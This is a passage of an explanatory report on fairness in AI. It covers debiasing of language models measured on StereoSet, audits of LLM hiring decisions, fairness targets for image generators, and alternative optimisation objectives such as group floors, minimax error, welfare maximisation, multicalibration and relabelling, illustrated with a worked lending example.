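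The test produces two percentages. The language score is the share of examples in which the model finds at least one of the relevant continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the share in which it finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference. A third number combines them:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

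A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction lowers the stereotype score to 55 and the language score to 80, the model is less biased and less coherent, but its combined score is still 80 × 45/50 = 72.

Chand and colleagues tried four corrections:

- Logit steering finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a bias, such as the difference between "he is" and "she is", and removes it from one layer of the network.
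- Activation patching removes the same direction from the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes a few of the model's learned parameters so that stereotypes and anti-stereotypes become equally probable.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype.

They applied each method to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from families such as Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each of the 160 interventions targeted one kind of bias (race, religion, gender or profession), and they measured all four kinds after each intervention. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of the 160 cases (20.6%). Scores for the other three biases became significantly worse in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%).

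Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entanglement, meaning that a model's representations of race, religion and gender overlap because its training texts mention them together. Removing a direction that represents gender can therefore also change how the model represents religion.

Another possible cause is general damage to the model. If a correction makes a model less coherent, its combined score can fall for every topic, including the targeted one. For example, interventions against profession bias lowered the score for profession by 3.16 points on average. Language scores fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. But general damage is not the whole explanation, because many interventions reduced the targeted stereotype and strengthened another.

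StereoSet is also a weak test of bias. Other researchers have criticised its spelling and grammar and questioned whether all its "stereotypes" are harmful. The dataset reflects modern English-speaking cultures. Chand and colleagues had only 78 examples for religion, so changing one answer could move the stereotype score by 1.3 points. This may partly explain why religion had both the largest improvements and the largest losses from corrections aimed at other biases. BiasEdit was trained on StereoSet examples, which gave it an advantage in the test.

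The finding applies most directly to small models edited after training. Current commercial models are much larger, and their developers usually train them to avoid many kinds of bias at once.

### Hiring decisions

Hiring tests are closer to real use. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. The applicants came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans.

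GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. For gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

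Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the original bias first reversed it and later brought it close to zero, which would make the reversal a side effect of the correction. The audit can't confirm this explanation, because it compares finished models that also differ in size, training data and maker. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of black names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

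Equal interview rates would not ensure equal pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models rated women as more qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire the women. The same models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for a man. An auditor who measured only hiring would conclude that the bias was against men and miss the difference in pay.

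Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap, though a smaller one. They gave five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the men, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", and these descriptions accounted for much of the gap. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

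Keita and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Karvonen and Marks instructed models to avoid bias. The instructions stopped working once the prompt contained realistic detail, and the models then favoured black and female candidates by up to 12 points in interview rates. A developer who tests an instruction only on short, artificial prompts could therefore miss a large bias. None of these hiring audits covers a model released after April 2026.

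### Declaring the target

Some methods for making image generators fairer have an equal split built into their measure of success. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, remove information about sex and race from the numerical form of a prompt before the generator uses it. Their fairness score for k groups, where p is each group's share of the people shown, is

1 − (sum of |p − 1/k|) / (2(1 − 1/k))

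If a generator draws only men, the shares of men and women are 1 and 0, and the score is 0. That score is reasonable for 100 pictures of chief executives, but not for 100 pictures of the American Founding Fathers, who were all men. The method also moderately reduces image quality and how well images match the prompt. Fu and colleagues had to add random noise in the direction of particular groups to avoid overly neutral results, such as men who looked feminine.

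Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, make the target an explicit choice. The user can ask for equal shares, for the proportions in a country or the world, or for any other mix. The system then works in four steps:

1. A language model looks up the relevant proportions and records its sources and its confidence in them. If it finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of six skin tones.
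2. The language model writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin".
3. The generator draws a number of images for each prompt in proportion to the target. If the target for a group is 30%, it receives 15 of 50 images.
4. A program classifies the skin tones in the results. When the target is itself a mix of skin tones, the program also measures the error, which is the sum of (actual share − target share)² over the groups.

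Suppose the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, and the results are 60%, 30% and 10%. The error is 0.071 + 0.001 + 0.054 = 0.127. Nizam and Davis found about the same average error, 0.129, when they asked the generator Realistic Vision for 30 occupations without correction. When they set equal shares as the target, the error fell to 0.030. Three other generators, SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, also came closer to the target, but all four models are old.

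Two earlier methods did worse than no correction, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs, although the target was 33%. Nizam and Davis think the generator responds unevenly to words for skin tone. Captions in its training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so "dark" changes an image a great deal and "light" hardly changes it. A developer who checked only whether darker skin had become more common would have missed the overshoot.

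A declared target lets outsiders see and dispute the developer's choice, but it does not guarantee accuracy. A user who chose equal shares for German soldiers in 1943 would get inaccurate images like Gemini's. So might a user who asked for the real proportions, if the language model found no figures and the system fell back on equal shares. Nizam and Davis tested occupations and phrases such as "a smiling person", not historical scenes.

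Their system also sets many targets by race but measures skin tone, and the two do not correspond exactly. They did not check whether a word for skin tone also changes the clothing or background in an image. A user could declare a target that excludes a group, though the record would then show it.

### What "a doctor" should look like

Most prompts don't specify race or sex, which leaves open what mix of people an image generator should show. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers mainly favour either showing every group equally often or matching real proportions. In Nizam and Davis's example for "doctor", a language model returned a target of 55% white, 20% Asian, 6% black and 19% other, whereas equal shares would be 25% each.

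Supporters of equal shares can argue that real proportions partly reflect past exclusion, and that repeating them in millions of images makes that exclusion look normal. Supporters of real proportions can answer that equal shares may mislead people about how common a group is. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed such beliefs. If a generator showed as many black doctors as white ones, people might overestimate how many black doctors there are, and so see less reason to remove the barriers to black people becoming doctors.

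Each answer also requires further choices. Equal shares depend on the list of groups. White people would make up a quarter of the doctors if the list had four racial groups, and a seventh if it had seven. Real proportions depend on the country and the year. For some prompts, the available statistics are suspect. Nizam and Davis refused to use American arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because the records reflect how the police operate as well as who commits crimes.

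The two sides can agree on part of the correction. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which a generator drew women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, although women made up 25% of the engineers in its training data. Raising the share to 25% would bring the pictures closer to both the training data and an equal split. The two sides disagree about whether to raise it further, to 50%.

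Nizam and Davis propose letting users decide, which avoids imposing one answer on everyone. But many people will never change a setting, so the developer's default will still determine most images. The developer could ask the public what the default should be, or have the chatbot ask the user when a prompt is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point to a similar solution in translation, where software can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify sex.

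Whatever the target, someone also has to decide how far from it a generator's output may fall. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure the distance from a target without defining an acceptable distance. This tolerance determines how many images an auditor needs. If a generator draws women half the time for a given prompt, the share of women in a sample of 50 images will often be anywhere from 36% to 64% by chance. To estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 385 images for that prompt alone.

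## Other ways to state fairness as a goal for an optimiser

An optimiser that has to close a gap between groups may do so by making the better-off group worse off. Researchers have proposed other targets that avoid this problem. Some limit how badly any group may fare, and some replace the gap with a measure of people's welfare. Others change what the system predicts, or take the target from people's judgments of what is fair. Each can prevent some side effects but also allows others.

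### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a floor m under some rate in every group:

maximise accuracy

subject to rate in g ≥ m for every group g

Fairness can be stated as a floor, a minimum rate that every group must reach. Which rate to use depends on the harm. It could be the selection rate if the harm is being refused a loan, the true positive rate if it is a missed cancer, or the share of flags that are correct if it is a false match by the police. Lowering the better-off group's rate (levelling down) does not help to meet the floor, so the optimiser gains nothing from it.

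Mittelstadt and colleagues try many combinations of thresholds, with one threshold per group. They record each combination's accuracy and its lowest group rate, and discard any combination that another beats on both. The developer then picks the most accurate remaining combination whose lowest group rate meets the floor.

In tests on the Adult census data, enforcing demographic parity steadily lowered the selection rate for men as the gap closed. Raising a floor on selection rates instead increased the rate for women until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Reducing the gap to a given size this way usually lowers accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint does. A lower floor can give women the same selection rate as parity does without reducing the rate for men, though some of the gap then remains. These results come from the training data, so they show how the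 method works but not how well it would perform on new people.

Suppose a regulator requires the invented lender to accept at least 85% of the people in each group who would repay. The lender already accepts 89.3% of them in A. In B it accepts 340 out of 440 and needs to accept 374. The other 34 must come from the lowest band, where only one person in five repays, so the lender has to make 170 more loans, of which 136 end in default. These loans cut its earnings by 102, from 480 to 378. Nobody in A loses a loan, so the floor prevents levelling down, but it still harms borrowers in B. On the earlier assumptions about credit scores, B's mean score falls by 2.0 points instead of rising by 5.8.

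A lender that may not use group membership has to treat the lowest band the same way in both groups. It can meet the floor by accepting 34% of that band, or 170 loans in B and 102 in A, at a cost of about 163. No reliable borrower loses a loan, whereas blind parity led the lender to refuse its 600 best applicants. But about 82 people in A now also default.

Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the level of the floor to local discussion. They accept that levelling up will produce more false positives and want institutions to pay for follow-up, such as more frequent cancer screening. Such follow-up works better in medicine than in lending, because a second test can correct a false alarm but a defaulted loan stays on the borrower's record.

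### The best result for the worst-off group

Minimax fairness needs no floor chosen in advance. It selects the model h whose worst-off group has the lowest possible error:

minimise over h the largest error_g(h) among the groups g

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) solves this as a game between two parts of one program, a "learner" and a "regulator". Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data. In every round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(s × that group's error), where s is the step size. If two groups have equal weights and errors of 10% and 30%, one round with s = 1 changes their weights to 45% and 55% of the total. For each decision, the finished system uses a model picked at random from all the rounds.

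With K groups, the game needs at most ln K/(2ε²) rounds to get within ε of the best possible result. For four groups and an ε of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is feasible for linear regression but usually not for yes-or-no classification.

A minimax model makes the highest group error as low as possible, so every group does at least as well as it would under any available model with equal errors. For example, if an available model has an error of 35% in every group, no group has an error above 35% under the minimax model.

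Diana and colleagues compared two methods on 4,904 COMPAS records, with groups defined by race and by sex. The minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% across groups. When they used the penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues to equalise errors, every group's error rate was 38–39%. Both methods used the same kind of classifier, and they measured the errors on the training records.

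The target fails if it covers only one kind of mistake, because a court can reduce every group's false positive rate to zero by flagging nobody. Diana and colleagues therefore also minimise overall error subject to a ceiling on each group's error. On the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst-off group. A ceiling of 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and a ceiling of zero raised it to 44%.

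A minimax error target would not change the invented lender's policy, because one threshold already minimises mistakes in both groups. The lender makes 260 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in A (200 defaults and 60 refusals of people who would repay) and 260 in B (160 and 100). Under this unchanged policy, applicants in B who would repay remain less likely to get a loan than those in A. The minimax target makes a difference only when a single model cannot minimise every group's error at once. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, reports a comparison in which ordinary training was already minimax optimal, so the special methods gave indistinguishable solutions.

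Using the minimax target with neural networks brings another difficulty. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, calling the method group DRO. In one test, a network learned to recognise blond hair from 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
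|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

At first group DRO did not help, because the network had learned every training photograph and no group had any training error left to reduce. Stopping training early prevented this, so the weights had an effect and the worst-off group's accuracy more than doubled. Average accuracy fell by about three points, so minimax training can still make some groups worse off than ordinary training does.

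Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding C/√n to each group's training error, where n is the group's size and C is a number the developer tunes. This gives small groups more priority because their results tend to get worse on new data. *M²FGB* (2025) builds the minimax target into gradient boosting, a method that combines many small models, and reports results competitive with other fairness methods.

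The worst-off group may simply be the one with the least accurate labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group's labels are very noisy, the model will either fit the noise or fail to equalise the groups' losses. In the chest X-ray study, label quality was lowest for patients over 80. A minimax program could keep increasing the weight on those patients to remove errors that exist only in the labels, making predictions worse for everyone else.

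### Comparing groups that are not equally predictable

Equal errors can also mean different things in different groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of the possible improvement a model achieves for each group:

relative improvement = (error of a simple guess − error of the model) / (error of a simple guess − error of the best model for that group)

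The simple guess might be the average income of all workers. Han and colleagues choose the model that makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, a rule for dividing gains between parties who prefer different deals.

In one test of the new target, models predicted incomes in North Dakota from age alone. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for white workers'. An existing target, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall between a group's results and those of its own best model. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement over the simple guess for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, which means that predictions for white workers were worse than the simple guess. The new target achieved 57% for both groups.

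Such differences were common. Han and colleagues compared 400 combinations of state, grouping and input, and the possible improvements were within 25% of each other in only 27% of the combinations. Each of these models used a single input, so models with richer data might show smaller differences.

This target can't make any group worse off than the simple guess does, because the guess scores zero for every group and the best available minimum is therefore at least zero. The guarantee is weak when a better system is already in use. If the guess has an error of 10 for some group and the current system has an error of 4, a new model with an error of 7 meets the guarantee but nearly doubles that group's error.

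### Closing a gap without harming anyone

A stricter condition compares each group's results with those of an ordinary model. Tan and colleagues used it in the NH-Fair benchmark, where many published methods failed it. As a constraint, it reads:

minimise the gap between groups

subject to error_g(new model) ≤ error_g(ordinary model) for every group g

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FairSDE, a system that trains a separate "expert" model for each group, then gives each group either its expert or the ordinary model. An integer program, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices, selects the combination that best balances a small gap against high accuracy while meeting the no-harm condition. A solution always exists because every group can keep the ordinary model.

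A model that does no harm compared with the ordinary model can still do harm compared with the best one available. One trial tested FairSDE on detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in two groups defined by sex. The table gives the AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model for both | 80.45 | 82.02 | 1.57 |
| Experts for both | 82.17 | 83.13 | 0.95 |
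| Combination with the smallest gap | 82.17 | 82.02 | 0.15 |

The integer program selected the last row, which gives group 2 a worse model than it could have had and does not benefit group 1. A second version of FairSDE avoids this by giving each group whichever model did better for that group on a separate set of records.

That check can also go wrong. In another trial, the second version kept the ordinary model for group 1 because that model had done better on the separate records, although the expert did better on the test images. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that, with finite data, no training procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups, even if the data contain no errors and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so a developer who knows more about the problem may do better.

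Unlike FairSDE, the method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) doesn't need to know each person's group. It divides people into groups itself and trains a classifier for each one, so that every group does better with its own classifier than with another's. The groups it forms may not match those a regulator cares about.

With any of these methods, someone has to decide what counts as harm. If the hypothetical lender must reach parity without lowering either group's approval rate, it has to make 200 more loans in group B's lowest band.

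| Requirement | Change in policy | Lender earns | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 480 | +5.8 |
| Parity | Refuse 200 people in A | 440 | +5.8 |
| 85% floor on true positive rates | 170 more loans in B | 378 | −2.0 |
| Parity, with no fall in approvals | 200 more loans in B | 360 | −3.4 |

If harm means a lower mean credit score than under the original policy, the lender can't reach parity without harming a group. Lending more to B's lowest band would lower B's mean score, and refusing loans to people in A's middle band would lower A's.

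### Maximising welfare

Some researchers would drop parity altogether. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show that equal selection rates, equal error rates and bans on using protected attributes often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off. A welfare objective counts the outcomes directly:

maximise W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

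Here u is how well off each person is under the policy and w is how much that person's welfare counts. Equal weights give the utilitarian objective. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the objective economists associate with John Rawls. If the weights and utilities are known and places are limited, the solution is to select the people with the largest weighted gains until the places run out.

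Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use this formula to examine ordinary classifiers. They prove that any decisions that minimise a training loss also maximise welfare under some set of weights. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person gains from being selected. If a lender treats two borrowers as equally deserving, but one would gain twice as much from a loan, that borrower's welfare implicitly counts half as much. An auditor can calculate these weights and consider whether they are defensible.

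They also study what happens when an engineer tightens a parity constraint, measuring a group's welfare by how many of its members the classifier selects. For support vector machines, a common type of classifier, tightening a constraint that affects the decisions always increases the learner's loss. But it doesn't necessarily help either group, and it can leave both worse off.

The invented lender shows how this can happen. If it is not allowed to use group membership, its cheapest way to narrow the gap is to refuse people in the top band.

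| Largest gap allowed | Selected in A | Selected in B | Lender earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70% | 50% | 480 |
| 10 points | 50% | 40% | 300 |
| 0 points | 30% | 30% | 120 |

Each step improves the fairness metric but reduces the number of people in each group who get a loan. A welfare objective that counted loans to creditworthy people as a benefit would rank the three policies in the opposite order.

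*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) suggests putting a preference for diversity into the objective instead of constraining the policy. For the lender, this could be a bonus β for every loan to someone in B:

maximise earnings + β × number of loans to B

The lender gains nothing by refusing people in A, so the bonus doesn't cause levelling down. But the result is hard to control when many people have the same score. A loan to B's lowest band loses 0.6 on average, so a bonus of 0.5 changes nothing and a bonus of 0.7 leads the lender to accept all 500 people in the band.

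The measure of welfare matters as much as the weights. Each loan to B's lowest band reduces the borrower's credit score by 46 points on average, so if welfare includes only credit scores, no positive weight on B can justify the loan. Suppose the borrowed money is also worth 60 points to the borrower, and a point is worth 0.01 of the lender's earnings. The borrower then gains 0.14 on average and the lender loses 0.6, so the loan raises total welfare only if the borrower's welfare counts more than about four times as much as the lender's profit.

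Welfare can also be a constraint on ordinary training. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a proposal that adds up everyone's utility and sets a minimum for the total. This minimum prevents a large overall loss, but one group's gains can still offset another's losses in the total.

### Thresholds based on costs and benefits

A decision-theoretic threshold is a simpler version of the same idea. If detaining a defendant costs c, preventing a crime is worth b and the defendant's risk is r, detention has an expected value of br − c. The court should therefore detain people when

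r > c/b

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk. Solving the problem requires only accurate risk estimates and agreement on this ratio, not special fairness software.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this rule can be best for each group as well as for society. In most violent crimes the victim knows the offender, so detaining a dangerous defendant mostly benefits the defendant's own community. If the harms of detention also fall within that community and are similar for everyone, moving the threshold for one group makes that group worse off on average.

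This prevents the deliberate mistakes that parity requires, but error rates and detention rates can still differ widely between groups. The argument also weakens when its assumptions fail. Jail may do more damage in a community where many people are already in jail, which could justify a higher threshold for its members. A lender that doesn't have enough capital for every good applicant has to decide whose loans matter most. If a college's students benefit from a diverse class, the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else gets in.

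The costs may also be hard to agree on. Anderson and colleagues used dollar costs to evaluate the urinary infection calculator. But a parent who would accept ten needless catheters to avoid one missed infection would want a different threshold from one who would accept only three, even if they agreed about the child's risk.

### Calibration in many overlapping subgroups

A cost-based threshold works only if the scores are accurate, and calibration for two large groups doesn't ensure this, as the example of the bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone showed. Multicalibration requires scores to be close to the truth in every subgroup S on a long list, even when the subgroups overlap:

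|P(Y = 1 | R = r, S) − r| ≤ α for every S on the list and every score r

Here α (alpha) is the largest error allowed. A program can meet the requirement by repeating two steps:

1. Find a subgroup whose members share a score that differs from their actual repayment rate by more than α.
2. Move their score to that rate.

Suppose everyone in one neighbourhood has a score of 60%, but the half with high incomes repay 80% of the time and the half with low incomes repay 40% of the time. The program changes the two groups' scores to 80% and 40%, and the bank can now tell which applicants are more likely to repay.

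The process has to end, because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Correcting a score that is wrong by d for a share q of the population lowers the average squared error by q × d². That error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. If the program ignores sets smaller than 1% of the population and allows errors of up to 0.05, it makes at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections.

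Multicalibration avoids levelling down, because it never makes one group's scores less accurate to match another's. It also catches discrimination that comes from ignoring useful information, as long as the list contains the right subgroups. But it does nothing about unequal error rates that result from different levels of risk. The invented lender's scores are already accurate, so multicalibration would leave its decisions unchanged. It also can't correct a biased outcome measure, such as arrests.

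### Changing what the system predicts

The remedy for a bad outcome measure is to predict a different one. In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) explains that the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how much care the patient needed. Health systems had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

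The change to the objective is small:

minimise the average of loss(score, need) instead of loss(score, cost)

Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on white patients and $800 on black patients, and selects anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A white patient then qualifies with a need of 10, while a black patient needs to reach 12.5. The predictions can still be perfectly accurate and calibrated for both groups, so an auditor who compared them with actual costs would find no errors.

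Selecting patients by need would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, 288 of every 1,000 would move from other patients to black patients. Those places would go to sicker patients, so this isn't levelling down.

Changing the label is more precise than a parity constraint, which could raise the share of black patients without choosing the sickest. It can also improve both fairness and real accuracy, even if the system becomes less accurate at predicting cost. Amsterdam instead reweighted its training cases and kept the label "investigation-worthy", which depended on its own staff's judgment.

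Changing the label can introduce a different bias. A count of diagnosed illnesses seems closer to need than spending does, but it can understate the need of people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses. Researchers may need to test several labels against a measure that is harder to distort, such as blood pressure readings from a survey of the whole population. Even a perfect measure of need wouldn't settle whether places should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most.

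### Learning the target from people

Developers can also infer a target from people's choices. Suppose someone compares two of the invented lender's policies. The original policy earns 480 and has a gap of 20 points, while parity by refusing people in A earns 440 and has no gap. If the person values a policy at

earnings − w × gap

then choosing parity means that w is above 2, because 480 − 20w is less than 440. The next question can offer parity at a higher or lower price. Each answer narrows the possible range of w, and the optimiser then maximises the formula with the estimated weight.

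Comparisons can also show that the formula is wrong. Reaching parity by accepting more people in B earns 360, while reaching it by refusing people in A earns 440. Neither policy has a gap, so the formula always ranks the second higher. Someone who prefers the first must value something else, such as the number of loans. If each loan adds v, the policies score 360 + 1,400v and 440 + 1,000v, so this person's v must be above 0.2. A developer who learns this can avoid levelling down. But the same person might choose differently after hearing that 160 of the 200 extra borrowers in B will default, so the learned target can miss any harm that the questions leave out.

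Another method asks people which applicants should get similar treatment. Each pair that a judge considers alike adds a constraint:

|chance of a loan for x − chance of a loan for y| ≤ γ

Here γ (gamma) is a small tolerance. A penalty method like that of Agarwal and colleagues can then search for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints. This avoids the need to specify a distance between every pair of people, which Dwork and colleagues found hard to justify. But the constraints don't directly protect the pairs that nobody judged. And as Fleisher pointed out, adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they share.

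The harder problem is disagreement over the welfare weights. Hu and Chen note that economists have inferred them from existing policies, theories of justice, surveys and experiments, and these sources can give different weights. Upstart and its monitor, for example, disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller racial gap.

In an interview with Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, information systems researcher Jing Tian gives the example of software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A doctor might want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate might want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator might want to treat as many patients as possible. Suppose they rank the three policies as follows.

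| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Same criteria | Underserved first | Most patients |
| Advocate | Underserved first | Most patients | Same criteria |
| Administrator | Most patients | Same criteria | Underserved first |

Two of the three prefer using the same criteria over putting underserved patients first, two prefer putting underserved patients first over treating the most patients, and two prefer treating the most patients over using the same criteria. Whichever policy the hospital chooses, a majority would rather have another. Asking more questions would reveal the rankings more precisely but wouldn't produce a winner. The hospital needs a rule for combining the answers, and choosing that rule is itself a question of fairness.

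### Whether any fixed target can work

One objection to all these targets is that each is a formula written in advance, and the optimiser will eventually raise its score on that formula in ways that don't serve the formula's purpose. The lender could meet the 85% floor by making 170 loans of $10 each, at almost no cost and with almost no benefit to anyone. If a regulator set a minimum loan size, the lender might then raise its interest rates. Something similar happened when Meta met its target for housing ads, which counted impressions rather than the number of people the ads reached.

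Tian argues that fairness, like cybersecurity, needs continual work, so organisations should keep revising their fairness target. Tian and colleagues propose a framework that divides a system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents monitor each part and flag new fairness gaps, and people decide which ones matter. The agents then propose and test changes, which people must approve. Tian wants closer human oversight where the stakes are higher, so a program that recommends products could make routine changes almost alone, but one that helps decide who gets medical treatment could not.

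Monitoring could prevent much of the harm in the lending example. Before making all 170 loans, the lender could make 20, chosen at random, and wait to see how many are repaid. The loans raise the borrowers' average score only if more than about 58% of them repay. If only four of the 20 repaid, the lender could stop, because a result that low would occur less than one time in a thousand if the true rate were 58%. Sixteen people would have defaulted instead of 136. The lender would have to track credit scores, though, because the true positive rate alone would rise steadily towards the floor without revealing the harm.

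Ragnedda and Ruiu think outsiders must be able to challenge the target itself. An audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective can give a political choice the appearance of a technical one, which they call "bias laundering". They want every important audit to answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the computers?
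- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Asking the first question would have exposed the use of cost in place of need. The third covers burdens that error rates don't measure, such as the time applicants spend on appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. Current rules give these communities little such influence. The European Union's AI Act encourages their participation "where appropriate" but doesn't always require it. By August 2026, the EU had agreed to postpone the relevant requirements for high-risk systems.

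A right to be heard also doesn't give people the power to decide. Amsterdam's benefit recipients asked the city to stop its project, but the city still tested the model on real applicants.
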